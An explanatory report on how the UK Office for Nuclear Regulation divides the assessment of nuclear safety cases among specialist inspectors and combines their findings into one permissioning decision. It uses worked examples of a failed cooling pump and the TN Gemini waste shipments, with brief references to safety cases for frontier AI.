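# Assessing safety cases by technical discipline: UK nuclear practice and its use for frontier AI

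## Safety cases and ONR's specialist inspectors

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. Every company that runs a licensed nuclear site in Great Britain must write one, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether it is adequate. A power station's safety case covers subjects as different as the ageing of steel and the staffing of the night shift, which is more than any one engineer can assess. ONR therefore divides the work among specialist inspectors, who each assess the part in their own discipline, and a lead inspector combines their findings into one recommendation. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A regulator that received one would also have to decide who is competent to assess each part.

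### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that inspectors have used since June 2026, divides the reasoning of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the author can show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR's example is that the fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release" in normal running and in foreseeable faults. Fission products are the radioactive fragments left when uranium splits, and the metal tube around the fuel holds them in. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence. For example, the tube fails only above a certain temperature, and the cooling system keeps the fuel below it even after a pump has stopped. Evidence is the facts that support the argument, such as calculations, checks on the computer code behind them, experimental results, operating records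 and data on how people perform.

An inspector can find fault with the claim, the argument or the evidence. The claim may leave out one way of running the plant, or the argument may assume that two failures never coincide. The evidence may include test results from a different kind of fuel.

The documents usually form a hierarchy, with an overall safety report at the top and analysis reports, test data and training records at the bottom. ONR doesn't prescribe a layout or vocabulary, and it tells inspectors not to insist on either. It does ask the dutyholder, the organisation that owns the case and is legally responsible for safety, to point out the case's weak spots and uncertainties. The symptoms ONR lists of cases where this has gone wrong include a "good news culture", problems deferred to an action plan with uncertain dates, and expert judgement that aims at a positive answer. Sometimes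 a case seems to contain all the expected elements but doesn't show clearly how they fit together. ONR's guide also has an appendix on the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard, after its safety case had missed the danger.

At the early design stage, a safety case is mostly a statement of intent and principles. The dutyholder must develop the arguments and evidence in full before the plant operates, and must then review the whole case periodically, normally at least every ten years.

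### Why the dutyholder has to make the argument

British law mostly leaves operators to decide how to build a reactor, but sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 require employers to ensure the safety of their workers and of other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express the same duty as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, treats the two phrases as interchangeable for assessment purposes. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

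The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 also forbids anyone to operate defined kinds of installation without a licence from ONR, and condition 23 of the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. Some legal requirements are numerical, such as the radiation dose limits in the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, but the Acts do not specify how many pumps a reactor needs. The dutyholder has to argue that it has done what is reasonably practicable, and ONR has to decide whether the argument is sound.

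One reason for this arrangement is responsibility. Under ONR's draft principles, the licensee has prime responsibility for safety throughout the installation's life and cannot delegate it. If the state had specified the design, an operator could answer after an accident that it had built what the rules required. Another reason is that ONR regulates gas-cooled reactors, a pressurised water reactor, fuel factories and old waste silos, and a rule that suits one of these may make no sense at another. ONR's guide takes a third reason from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which is that having to make a safety case should push people to think hard, for themselves, about how to reduce the risk.

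This approach leaves uncertainty, because an operator cannot look up how much risk reduction is enough and two competent inspectors may disagree. Relevant good practice, meaning the established standards and methods against which an inspector judges whether a measure is adequate, reduces that uncertainty. Under the UK principles in *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry*, dutyholders in most cases approach the ALARP duty by applying such practice and showing evidence that they have. Relevant good practice is not itself law. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy that classes it as a regulatory concept and lists where inspectors may look for it, from Approved Codes of Practice and regulators' own guidance to industry and international sources. ONR wrote the policy in response to the government's 2025 nuclear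 regulatory review, which had criticised how inspectors use the concept.

Inspectors also have little relevant good practice to draw on when a technology is new. ONR and the Environment Agency had this problem when they ran a trial on how to regulate AI inside nuclear plants, according to *The United Kingdom’s Tenth National Report* (2026), which ONR wrote on behalf of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). In such cases, inspectors have to rely much more on the argument itself.

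### ONR's purposes, staff and structure

Parliament created ONR through the Energy Act 2013 and gave it five purposes, which ONR set out again in October 2025 in the introduction to its technical guides. They are:

- nuclear safety, the protection of people from radiation risks at nuclear sites
- conventional health and safety on those sites, such as falls and accidents with machinery
- security against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, including by computer
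- safeguards, which ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses
- the transport of radioactive material

A safety case in ONR's sense concerns nuclear safety. ONR's other purposes have their own plans and documents, and the safety case must be consistent with them.

ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) gives an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff for the year and a headcount of 679 on 31 March 2026. About three-fifths of the staff are inspectors. DESNZ counted 430 inspectors and 279 support staff on 31 December 2024. The inspectors cover 36 licensed sites. ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) gives a budget of £110.8 million. The industry pays nearly all of it, because ONR charges licensees and applicants for the staff time they take up. The government pays around 5%.

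The national report attributes ONR's independence from DESNZ, the department responsible for energy supply, to its sponsorship by the Department for Work and Pensions. On 2 July 2026 the government announced that DESNZ would take over sponsorship on 1 August. Ministers still cannot direct ONR's regulatory functions in a particular case.

ONR organises site regulation by directorate and technical expertise by specialism, and the specialisms span the directorates. ONR's *Senior Leadership Team* (2026) shows four regulatory directorates as of April: New Reactors; Operating Facilities; Sellafield, Decommissioning, Fuel and Waste; and Futures. ONR assigns each inspector to a specialism. A Head of Profession is responsible for the competence of that specialism's inspectors and allocates them to the directorates. An inspector who has assessed a type of component at one station can therefore assess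 it at another and hold both to the same standard. In December 2023, *Regulatory Directorate Structure* (2023) still showed a separate directorate for civil nuclear security and safeguards, but ONR has since allocated security specialists in the same way as the rest.

Specialists are scarce, so ONR has to ration them. Its *Deputy Chief Nuclear Inspector Candidate Brief* (2026) makes the deputy chief nuclear inspector responsible for allocating specialists, in consultation with the directors, and for resolving disputes between the directors. The post was vacant in April 2026.

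### What inspectors in each specialism ask

| Specialism | What its inspectors examine | What they ask of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault analysis: fault studies | How a fault develops physically and how the safety measures respond | What can go wrong, how fast, and do the safety measures stop it in time? |
| Fault analysis: fuel and core | The behaviour of nuclear fuel in the reactor core | Can the operator keep the core under control and the fuel cool enough? |
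| Fault analysis: probabilistic safety analysis | Models of how often failures combine | How likely is each route to an accident, and which failures matter most? |
| Human factors | Tasks, procedures, control rooms, workload | Can people do what the case relies on them to do, in the time and conditions they would have? |
| Structural integrity | Reactor pressure vessels, nuclear pipework, boiler tubes, graphite cores | Could a defect or ageing break this component, and how does the dutyholder know? |
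| Control and instrumentation | Sensors, alarms, automatic protection and their software | Will the system act when needed, and what happens if it fails or acts wrongly? |
| Mechanical engineering | Ventilation, lifting gear, fuel-handling machines, pressure systems | Will the equipment work on demand throughout its life? |
| Electrical engineering | Grid connections, switchboards, generators, batteries | Does each safety system still have power after the normal supply has gone? |
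| Civil engineering | Foundations, buildings, containment structures | Will the structure carry its loads and still do its safety job? |
| Internal hazards | Fire, flooding, explosion and dropped loads on the site | Could one event disable several safety measures at once? |
| External hazards | Earthquakes, extreme weather, coastal flooding, climate change | Has the dutyholder planned for a severe enough event? |
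| Organisational capability | Staffing, competence, contractors, decision-making | Can this organisation deliver what the case promises? |
| Protective and cyber security | Theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, attacks on digital systems | Could someone defeat the safety measures on purpose? |

ONR also employs specialists in radiological protection, chemical engineering and emergency preparedness.

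Much of the other specialists' work depends on fault analysis. ONR describes this as how dutyholders identify all the events that could affect a facility's safety, work out the consequences, and find suitable means to prevent, protect against or mitigate them. A typical accident for a fault studies inspector is a pipe break that drains the coolant from a pressurised water reactor. ONR explains that the inspector has to understand how the nuclear reaction, heat and fluid behave under severe changes of pressure and temperature, and how far to trust the computer codes that predict this behaviour. The analysis sets requirements for equipment, such as how much water must arrive and how quickly, and the engineering inspectors then assess whether the pumps, valves and sensors can meet them.

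Most safety equipment has a backup, but a reactor has only one pressure vessel, so the structural integrity case has to show that the vessel will not break. The inspectors look at how stresses, materials, defects and degradation interact over the component's life.

Several disciplines in the table overlap. ONR's *Mechanical Engineering* assigns pressure systems to mechanical engineers and nuclear pipework to structural integrity, but many pipes belong to both categories. The same page says that the systems mechanical inspectors assess often contain elements from outside mechanical engineering, and that they then work with colleagues from other disciplines. At such an interface between disciplines, two inspectors may both assess the same matter, or each may leave it to the other.

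Security is the discipline most separate from the safety case, because inspectors assess it through security plans and against separate principles. ONR still expects the safety case to address how safety and security interact, and it tells safety inspectors to be aware of the limits of their legal powers and professional knowledge and to consult colleagues. The two aims can conflict. For example, a locked door delays an intruder but also delays an operator who has to reach a valve.

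### A failed cooling pump

Suppose a reactor has one cooling pump running and an identical one on standby, and the running pump stops. The safety case claims that an operator will start the standby pump from the control room before the fuel overheats. The invented figures that follow show how five specialists would divide this claim among themselves.

The fault analysis inspector first asks how long the fuel takes to reach its temperature limit after the coolant flow stops. The dutyholder says 40 minutes. The inspector then asks which computer code produced that number, whether anyone has checked the code against experiments, and what reactor power the calculation assumed.

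The control and instrumentation inspector examines how the operator finds out about the fault. An alarm sounds 8 minutes into the fault, when the coolant passes a set temperature. The inspector asks whether a flow sensor would detect the fault sooner, and whether one failed component could both stop the pump and disable the alarm.

The human factors inspector then checks whether 20 minutes, the time allowed in the case, is enough for the operator to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, find the procedure and start the pump. The inspector asks whether the dutyholder timed real crews in a simulator or estimated the time at a desk. Simulator times can also be too short, because a crew that has been expecting the alarm all morning responds faster than one that gets it at 3 a.m. among thirty other alarms.

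The mechanical engineering inspector asks whether a pump that has stood idle for months will start, and how long it will take to reach full flow. These pumps take 5 minutes. Because the two pumps are identical, the inspector also asks whether a bad batch of bearings could make both fail.

So far the claim stands: 8 + 20 + 5 = 33 minutes, against 40 available.

The electrical engineering inspector asks why the first pump stopped. If the cause was a failed switchboard that also feeds the standby pump, the operator must first connect a backup supply, which takes another 10 minutes. The total is then 43 minutes, which is over the 40-minute limit, and the fuel overheats. Every figure may be correct, but different inspectors know about the 10-minute delay and the 40-minute limit.

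The shared switchboard also changes the probabilities, which are again a matter for fault analysis. Suppose the running pump fails once in ten years, the standby pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts, and the operator fails to start it in time once in a hundred. If these failures are independent, overheating happens about 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. If a switchboard failure also occurs once in a hundred years and always disables both pumps long enough to cause overheating, the frequency rises to 0.012 a year, or about once in 83 years. An analyst who treated the pumps as independent would understate the risk by a factor of six, even if every individual failure rate were correct.

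### Who becomes a specialist inspector

The general requirements in ONR's *Nuclear Safety Inspectors* are a good honours degree in a relevant science or engineering subject, chartered membership of a professional institution or equivalent standing, and experience in a responsible position in the nuclear or another high-hazard industry. Each specialism adds its own requirements. Applicants for control and instrumentation posts must know BS IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and those with a software background must understand modern techniques for analysing code. ONR also wants them to be able to explain the difficulties of complex safety systems to inspectors from other disciplines. For a human factors post advertised in 2026, ONR asked for a degree in psychology, human factors or a related subject, and experience of working with safety cases.

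These are senior jobs. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Inspector*, a 2026 advertisement for a specialist in probabilistic safety analysis, lists a salary of £83,292 to £100,032. ONR's *Band 3 Structural Integrity Inspector* requires the inspector to be able to lead the technical assessment of the structural integrity part of a safety case and judge whether it is adequate.

Inspectors need more than technical skill, because the post carries legal powers. Recruits train for about twelve months alongside other newcomers, with a technical mentor from their own specialism. During that time they hold a limited warrant, which excludes most powers of investigation and enforcement. To get the full warrant, they attend an interview and provide evidence of their experience. The full warrant lasts five years, and renewing it requires legal refresher training and a new competence assessment. People from outside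 the high-hazard industries can enter by an "equivalence" route, and DESNZ reports that 54 had become full inspectors this way since 2021. Each specialism also keeps a matrix of the knowledge it needs and regularly assesses its members against it, so that ONR can see where it is short of expertise.

ONR hires outside help when its own staff are not enough. It has a panel of independent experts on natural hazards, a committee on graphite, and standing agreements with outside firms. Many of the firms that could advise ONR also work for the companies it regulates, a familiar problem for regulators of small, specialised industries. ONR consults the dutyholder about possible conflicts of interest before it uses a contractor, and employs contract staff who are not working for licensees.

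### The principles and guides

Inspectors from a dozen disciplines use a common standard for nuclear safety, the Safety Assessment Principles. ONR's June 2026 guide cites the 2014 edition, revised in 2020. ONR is replacing the principles completely. It opened a consultation on 27 July 2026, closed it on 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

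The draft has separate chapters on matters such as fault analysis, hazards, engineering, and leadership and management, so each specialist has an obvious place to start. Eight fundamental principles use "must" because they closely reflect legal and international obligations, while nearly all the others use "should". Inspectors pick the principles that suit the facility, and ONR tells them to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each one. A dutyholder may take a different approach if it can demonstrate an equivalent outcome. This flexibility keeps the principles consistent with a law that sets goals, but it leaves a good deal to the individual inspector's judgement.

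The Security Assessment Principles, which ONR issued in their current form in 2022, serve the same purpose for protective and cyber security, and a third set covers safeguards. The technical assessment guides sit below all three sets and help inspectors apply the principles to particular topics. Like the principles, the guides are not prescriptive. ONR writes them for its own staff and publishes them so that dutyholders can see what inspectors will expect.

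ONR has been cutting down this material, and its 2026 guide on safety cases merges two earlier ones. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, its deputy director for capability and standards, says the aim is to return the safety case to its original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk. ONR made no fundamental change to the standards it expects of a case, except where a dutyholder has used artificial intelligence to draft the text, compile the arguments or run the safety analysis. The dutyholder must now make clear where and how it did so, and must oversee the result well enough to be sure it is fit for purpose.

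## How specialist findings become one decision at ONR

In the example of the two cooling pumps, the operator's claim failed because both pumps drew power from one switchboard. Suppose the operator now proposes to give the standby pump its own switchboard. The work changes equipment that the safety case relies on, so the operator may need ONR's permission before starting. "Permissioning" is ONR's term for deciding whether a dutyholder may start, continue, change or stop an activity. Several specialists may assess the proposal, but ONR gives the operator one answer.

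ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) outlines the process for all of ONR's purposes, and ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) adds the detail for nuclear safety. Together they give these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early engagement | Lead inspector and dutyholder, sometimes with specialists | An understanding of the request, its hazards and its timing |
| Permissioning plan | Lead inspector, with specialists and the delivery lead | A list of the advice ONR needs and the form the permission will take |
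| Specialist assessment | Specialist inspectors | Assessment reports |
| Project assessment report | Lead inspector | A recommendation with reasons |
| Acceptance review | Delivery lead | Acceptance or rejection of the report |
| Decision | Lead inspector, an independent checker and a person with delegated authority | A formal letter to the dutyholder |

The delivery lead is the manager with authority over the decision. Titles vary. In ONR's *General inspection guide*, Heads of Regulation approve regulatory decisions, and many reports call the lead inspector the project inspector. ONR plans to modernise its guidance and review its processes during 2026/27, so the details may change again.

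### Before the request arrives

ONR often knows about a request long in advance. Reactors have to shut down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and they need ONR's consent to restart. ONR (2026) describes one reactor that received consent on 25 July 2022 and so had to shut down again within three years. ONR agreed to extend the period to 9 February 2026 so that the shutdown wouldn't coincide with others that needed the same contractors. The reactor shut down on 19 January for a planned 80 days, which gave both sides a date to work towards.

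A modification such as the new switchboard may come with less notice. The lead inspector meets the operator's staff to find out what they want to do, what the main hazards are, what evidence they are preparing and when they want an answer. ONR typically advises operators to plan for a permissioning period of three months, but this depends on the scope, timing and adequacy of the submission.

Early meetings can also prevent mistakes that would be expensive to undo. For example, the operator might plan to put the new switchboard in the same room as the old one, where one fire could destroy both. Changing the drawing costs very little, but moving the board after it and its cables are installed costs a great deal. Because the law weighs cost against risk, the operator could then argue that the safer position is no longer reasonably practicable. ONR tells inspectors to use early engagement where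 they suspect that a dutyholder will close off options in this way, depart from relevant good practice or adopt a novel approach. On large projects, specialists may visit the site or an off-site trial to decide what to examine later.

Starting too early is risky. Frequent meetings distract the dutyholder, and inspectors who comment on half-finished work may shape a case they must later judge. A dutyholder may also assume that ONR has accepted a draft because an inspector has seen it. ONR therefore expects the dutyholder's own final safety committee to clear a submission first. If time is short, ONR may take a mature draft so that inspectors can get to know it, but they should give no formal feedback until the real submission arrives.

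### The lead inspector's plan

The lead inspector next decides how much regulatory attention the request deserves. ONR lists the considerations without weighting them: the hazard, complexity, novelty, safety margins, the capability of the equipment, the effect on important systems, the case's claims about human performance, and the dutyholder's record.

Some requests need no specialist assessment. ONR can take a submission "for information only", and the dutyholder then proceeds under its own arrangements. For a simple, low-hazard activity that depends mostly on operators following existing procedures, an inspection may be enough. More significant work usually stops at a hold point, a stage the dutyholder may not pass until ONR releases it.

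For work that does need assessment, the plan records the scope of the activity, how ONR will release the hold point and which specialist advice the lead inspector wants. It should not prescribe the format of that advice or the detailed sample the specialists examine. For the switchboard, the lead inspector might ask for advice from electrical engineering, fault analysis, human factors and internal hazards, but wouldn't tell the electrical inspector which circuit diagrams to read. A lead inspector from another discipline would be poorly placed to choose them.

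The lead inspector also considers whether ONR's security, safeguards, transport or conventional safety inspectors should contribute, and whether another regulator has an interest. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (March 2026) announced arrangements for a "lead regulator model", which may change how the regulators share such work. The lead inspector may also order a readiness inspection to check on site that the dutyholder can do what the documents describe.

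### How a specialist assesses a submission

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, by ONR principal inspector Dallas (2022), explains how specialists should carry out their assessments. It defines assessment as making a judgement by considering relevant evidence. Before starting, specialists should know why ONR wants the assessment and where its scope ends, and should ask themselves whether they are competent to cover all of it.

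Inspectors should then work out what they expect to find before they read much of the submission. The electrical inspector could write down that a second switchboard needs an independent supply, overload protection, a separate cable route and a maintenance schedule. If the submission covers everything but the cable route, the inspector will notice. Someone who started on page one and checked each statement might find them all correct and miss the gap. Dallas regards omissions as often the most serious shortcomings, and this method is mainly meant to catch them. It works only as well as the inspector's list, which is harder to write for a technology with little relevant good practice.

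Specialists rarely read everything. They review the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, then sample mostly from matters that are significant, novel or very uncertain, with a few samples from less important areas. Dallas recommends "deep thin slice" sampling, in which the inspector examines a narrow subject in full depth. To check a claim that the new cables will survive a fire for an hour, the inspector might find the fire test that supports it, confirm that the test used the same cable, and then go to the plant to see which cable the contractor installed. A failure at any of these steps may reveal a general fault in how the operator checks its suppliers, even though the inspector looked at only one cable.

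The visit to the plant matters because the documents may describe an intended state that the plant never reached. For most inspections, Dallas considers three or four samples sufficient. Four random samples will include at least one faulty item 59% of the time if the fault affects one item in five (1 − 0.8⁴), but only about 19% of the time if it affects one in twenty. Inspectors improve these odds by choosing the items that worry them most, but a small sample is still much better at finding common weaknesses than rare ones. This supports the advice that an inspector who finds one weakness should assume it is not isolated and take more samples to see how far it extends.

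When time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples and keep the same depth. Dallas accepts that a dutyholder's deadline may affect the priority ONR gives to an assessment, but not the scope or depth the inspector considers necessary. Delay costs dutyholders money. Safety already competes with cost and production inside their organisations, which is one reason Dallas gives for having an independent assessor.

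### Verbal assurances

During the assessment, the specialist inspector sends queries to the dutyholder, who sometimes answers with a spoken assurance in a meeting. An engineer may say, for example, that the contractor tested every breaker before delivery. If the point is key to the judgement, the inspector should ask for the test records.

If there are no records, Dallas allows the inspector to accept the assurance when at least one of these conditions holds:

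- the case would stand without it
- it is straightforward, with little room for misunderstanding
- it is a matter of fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion
- the speaker is competent, informed and authorised to give it, and is not repeating what someone else said
- earlier regulatory work has already established the point

Read literally, "at least one" is a weak requirement, since a statement could pass just by being clear. For anything central to the submission, Dallas requires the dutyholder to supply further evidence, if necessary by repeating the test and recording it this time. The inspector must write down any assurance they accept and who gave it. This leaves a record for a later inquiry and reminds the speaker that they are answering for the dutyholder.

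### The rating

For formal permissioning work, the specialist also rates the submission green, amber or red. Green means it generally meets relevant good practice, with minor shortfalls at most, and the specialist should recommend permission. Amber means a significant shortfall against good practice or a significant failure in the quality of the case, and ONR should consider withholding permission. Red means a major failure to meet necessary standards or a case so inadequate that ONR must intervene promptly. ONR should then withhold permission and, if the case was meant to justify keeping a plant running, direct the dutyholder to shut it down. The inspector compares the findings with a list of indicators for each colour and picks the best overall fit. Dallas expects most dutyholders to be mostly green.

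The colour applies to the submission as the dutyholder formally made it, and inspectors do not rate drafts. Suppose the switchboard submission ignores the risk of fire, and the operator adds a fire barrier only after ONR presses for one. The final design may be sound, but the inspector should still rate the original submission for its significant shortfall. ONR can give permission and direct its follow-up at the operator's internal reviewers, who should have caught the problem first. Ordinary answers to queries do not count as improvements.

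Adding up the colours isn't enough to reach a decision, because an amber rating may describe a problem that the operator has since fixed. The lead inspector also has to read what the specialist concluded at the end of the assessment.

### The boundaries between specialisms

In the cable example, the electrical inspector checks that each switchboard has an independent supply, and the internal hazards inspector checks what would happen if a fire broke out in either switchboard room. Both sets of cables run along one corridor between the rooms and the pumps. The electrical inspector leaves fire to internal hazards, and the internal hazards inspector leaves cable routes to electrical engineering, so nobody examines the corridor, where one fire could stop both pumps.

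To prevent such gaps, Dallas sets a rule that inspectors should identify the likely interfaces at the start of any assessment and agree with each other how to manage them. They should also establish who speaks for the dutyholder in each area and where any other regulator's powers begin and end.

The rule is sensible, but it relies on inspectors foreseeing an interface at the start, when they know least about the submission. It also places the duty on the specialists, without assigning anyone to check afterwards that their samples covered the interface. The lead inspector's plan cannot serve as that check, because it lists which specialists will advise but not what each will sample. Specialists do record their own plans in ONR's case management system, and the lead inspector should hold meetings to find and resolve emerging problems. A lead inspector who compared the specialists' plans could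 spot an interface that none of them planned to sample, but ONR's permissioning guide doesn't specifically require that comparison.

### From assessment reports to a decision

The lead inspector gathers advice from the specialists and views from other regulators and the dutyholder's own safety committee and internal reviewers, then writes the project assessment report. ONR's *Project Assessment Reports* defines it as a document that "presents the case in support of a regulatory decision". ONR therefore has to give a conclusion and reasons that somebody else can examine, roughly as the dutyholder did for the plant.

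Specialists discuss areas of concern with the lead inspector as early as possible, so the assessment reports shouldn't contain surprises. Some shortfalls must be fixed before ONR gives permission. For those that can wait, ONR logs a regulatory issue, an entry in a database that tracks the dutyholder's progress. Issues range from level 4, the least serious, to level 1, the most serious.

The delivery lead reviews the project assessment report and accepts or rejects it. If the decision is a licence instrument (a formal letter under the site licence or the dutyholder's arrangements), the lead inspector prepares the letter and sends it for a mandatory independent check. ONR asks the checking inspector to confirm, among other things, that the report has been through acceptance, that the letter cites the right licence condition and documents, and that the decision is technically and legally sound.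 A person with delegated authority then issues the letter.

### The TN Gemini shipments

ONR's *Nuclear Restoration Services Limited TN Gemini* (2025) is a short project assessment report that shows how specialist findings lead to one decision. Nuclear Restoration Services, which is clearing the Harwell nuclear site, wanted to send drums of contaminated waste by road to Sellafield in a container called the TN Gemini. It planned about 25 shipments by December 2026. Transport has its own regulations and permissioning guide, but the report has the same basic form as one for a reactor.

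ONR had approved the container's design separately, but the shipments needed their own approval because the design fell short of the international transport rules in two respects. First, flammable gas could build up inside, and the makers had shown that the container could safely stay closed for 21 days, whereas the rules assume a year. Second, they had shown that it worked safely only down to −10 °C. Safety therefore depended on staff sending the container promptly and keeping it out of severe cold.

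That made human factors the main specialist discipline. The inspector examined the company's quality plans (the step-by-step instructions and checks for loading and sending the container), talked to the transport team and looked at records of earlier shipments. The plans could do more to prevent someone from missing the time or temperature limits, but the inspector decided that the company didn't have to improve them before ONR gave approval. The two limits were clear and simple for trained staff to follow, and earlier shipments had never come close to breaking the time limits. The cold would matter only in winter, and this was July, so there was also time to make the changes. The inspector logged a level 4 issue and recommended approval from a human factors perspective.

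A second inspector, who leads ONR's dealings with the company on transport, reviewed the company's management system, quality plans and emergency arrangements. This inspector also thought the plans for sending the container should guard better against late or cold shipments. The project assessment report refers this point to the human factors inspector's issue, so ONR kept one record of the problem both inspectors had noticed. A radiation shielding specialist helped check whether the company had answered two recommendations left over from ONR's approval of the design.

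The lead inspector begins the conclusion with "Based on the work carried out by ONR" and finds the company's arrangements adequate. The inspector then recommends that the head of ONR's transport authority approve the shipments for five years from 21 July 2025, the day after the old certificate expired. The company had applied in May.

A reader can follow the human factors advice from the finding to the reasons for letting the work go ahead. But the conclusion refers to the specialists' work only as a whole and does not say how much each finding counted. The human factors issue was still open, yet the section on matters arising states that there are none, presumably because a level 4 issue did not affect the permission. None of this seems wrong for a simple request on which every inspector recommended approval, but it means the TN Gemini report cannot show how a lead inspector would deal with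 specialists who recommended different things.

### When inspectors disagree

Specialists within one discipline can disagree, because an assessment report has a peer reviewer as well as an author. ONR's *LC19 construction or installation* (2013), an older assessment report, has separate sign-offs for the author, the peer reviewer and the senior inspector who accepted it. Peer review can catch errors that another specialist in the same discipline would recognise. It is less likely to reveal a gap between disciplines, since the reviewer may share the author's view of where their discipline ends.

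Inspectors first try to settle disagreements by talking to colleagues, the delivery lead and the professional lead (the senior inspector for the discipline concerned). If that fails, they can use the procedure in ONR's *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion* (2022). ONR aims for consensus but does not take decisions by committee. Consensus here means that people may still disagree with parts of a decision but do not object to it taking effect.

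Suppose the internal hazards inspector wants the fire barrier built in the corridor before the new switchboard enters service, but the lead inspector drafts a recommendation to let the operator build it a year later. The specialist can send a written request to ONR's regulatory oversight manager. The request must set out both views, who holds them, the main arguments and evidence for each, and the possible consequences of not adopting each one. ONR prefers the two sides to write the request together. If they find that they agree while writing it, the procedure ends.

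Otherwise the oversight manager has five working days to confirm that the procedure applies and to appoint an arbitrator, normally a manager one level above the people involved. A dispute between the author of an assessment report and its peer reviewer goes to the professional lead. A dispute over how the lead inspector has treated a specialist's advice goes to the delivery lead. The arbitrator meets both sides, takes internal or external advice if necessary, and records the judgement and its technical basis. Either side then has three working days to appeal to a higher level, and appeals can go as far as the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who is also ONR's chief executive.

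ONR should defer the disputed decision until the dispute procedure is complete. This gives a specialist influence, because a lead inspector cannot issue the permission while an objection is pending. The procedure does not cover permissions that ONR has already given, so a specialist has to object before the permission is given.

Using the delivery lead as arbitrator has a weakness, because the delivery lead normally accepts or rejects the project assessment report and is also one of the people with whom the specialist should first have raised the concern. ONR says that an arbitrator should have had no detailed involvement in the dispute, and the oversight manager can appoint someone else if there is a conflict of interest. In practice, this safeguard depends largely on someone pointing out the conflict.

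### The enhanced decision process

For a few exceptional decisions, ONR adds another layer of challenge before the delivery lead signs. ONR reserves it for decisions that:

- may raise risk for a time in order to reduce it in the long run
- depend heavily on strategic considerations
- are likely to attract outside scrutiny or press coverage
- are likely to meet a serious challenge from the dutyholder

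Emptying an old waste silo could meet the first condition. Disturbing the waste may be more dangerous this year than leaving it alone, but leaving it for decades may be worse.

The delivery lead or the division's director can start the consultation. The delivery lead reviews the project assessment report and, when ready to accept it, emails it unsigned to the consultees, who typically include another senior manager of the same rank and an independent inspector, often the most relevant professional lead. Each consultee must state in writing, nominally within five working days, whether they support the proposed decision, and must not confer with the others until everyone has replied. ONR's aim is to avoid groupthink. In an ordinary meeting, the first confident opinion may influence everyone who speaks afterwards.

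ONR endorses a decision only if every consultee supports it. If they cannot agree, the director may convene a panel, which can hear directly from the people who worked on the disputed topics. The delivery lead then signs the report, or rejects it and asks ONR or the dutyholder for more work.

The consultees' views are less independent than the no-conferring rule suggests, because they all start from the same report. If the lead inspector has left out the corridor fire, all of them may miss it. ONR also asks them for a view on the decision, not a second review of the report. The process is therefore a good test of whether experienced people would reach the same decision from the same account, but a weaker test of whether the account is complete.

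### Weighing one discipline against another

ONR's procedure specifies who advises, who recommends and who decides, but it gives no formula for weighing one discipline's findings against another's. The ratings are the closest thing to a formula. A red rating from a single specialist should be enough for ONR to withhold permission, but after an amber rating ONR only has to consider withholding it.

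The difficulty remains even when specialists can express their concerns in the same units. Suppose the operator can put the new switchboard beside the old one or in a distant room, and a worker has to close a breaker by hand at the new board when the running pump fails, which happens once in ten years. If the boards are side by side, the worker fails to act in time once in a hundred attempts, and a fire destroys both boards once in a thousand years. The fuel then overheats about 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.002 times a year. If the new board is in the distant room, a single fire can't reach both boards, but the longer walk doubles the worker's failure rate to one in fifty. The fuel still overheats about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years.

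The two options are equal, and a small change in either estimate would make one better than the other. If the fire happens only once in two thousand years, the nearby room is better, at 0.0015 a year. The lead inspector has to decide, without help from the arithmetic, how far to trust a fire frequency from one discipline and a human error rate from another. Many findings, such as doubts about the operator's staffing or the quality of its maintenance records, are never expressed as numbers.

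There is a good case for leaving the weighing of specialist findings to judgement, because a fixed weighting could not anticipate every plant and every kind of fault. But this allows some inconsistency. The *ONR post implementation review 2022 summary report*, which drew on stakeholder surveys and interviews, reports that inspectors' autonomy and cautious approach to risk can lead to differences between them. According to Dallas, an inspector who has to defend a judgement in court or at an inquiry must be able to show that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have carried out the same assessment. Two people who meet that standard could still reach different decisions, for example about which room a switchboard should go in.

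## The UK EPR design review and its control systems

The UK EPR is a pressurised water reactor designed by the French companies EDF and AREVA. Its safety case relied on two computer systems to protect the reactor after a fault, and assumed that they would almost never fail together. British inspectors did not accept that assumption. The dispute began in 2009 and took more than three years to settle, partly because the control and instrumentation inspectors who raised the issue could not settle it alone.

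### How the design review worked

The review was a Generic Design Assessment (GDA), in which the regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it on a particular site. ONR, then the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published the first guidance on this new process with the Environment Agency in January 2007. Four designs entered that July, but by the end of 2008 only the UK EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000 were still under assessment.

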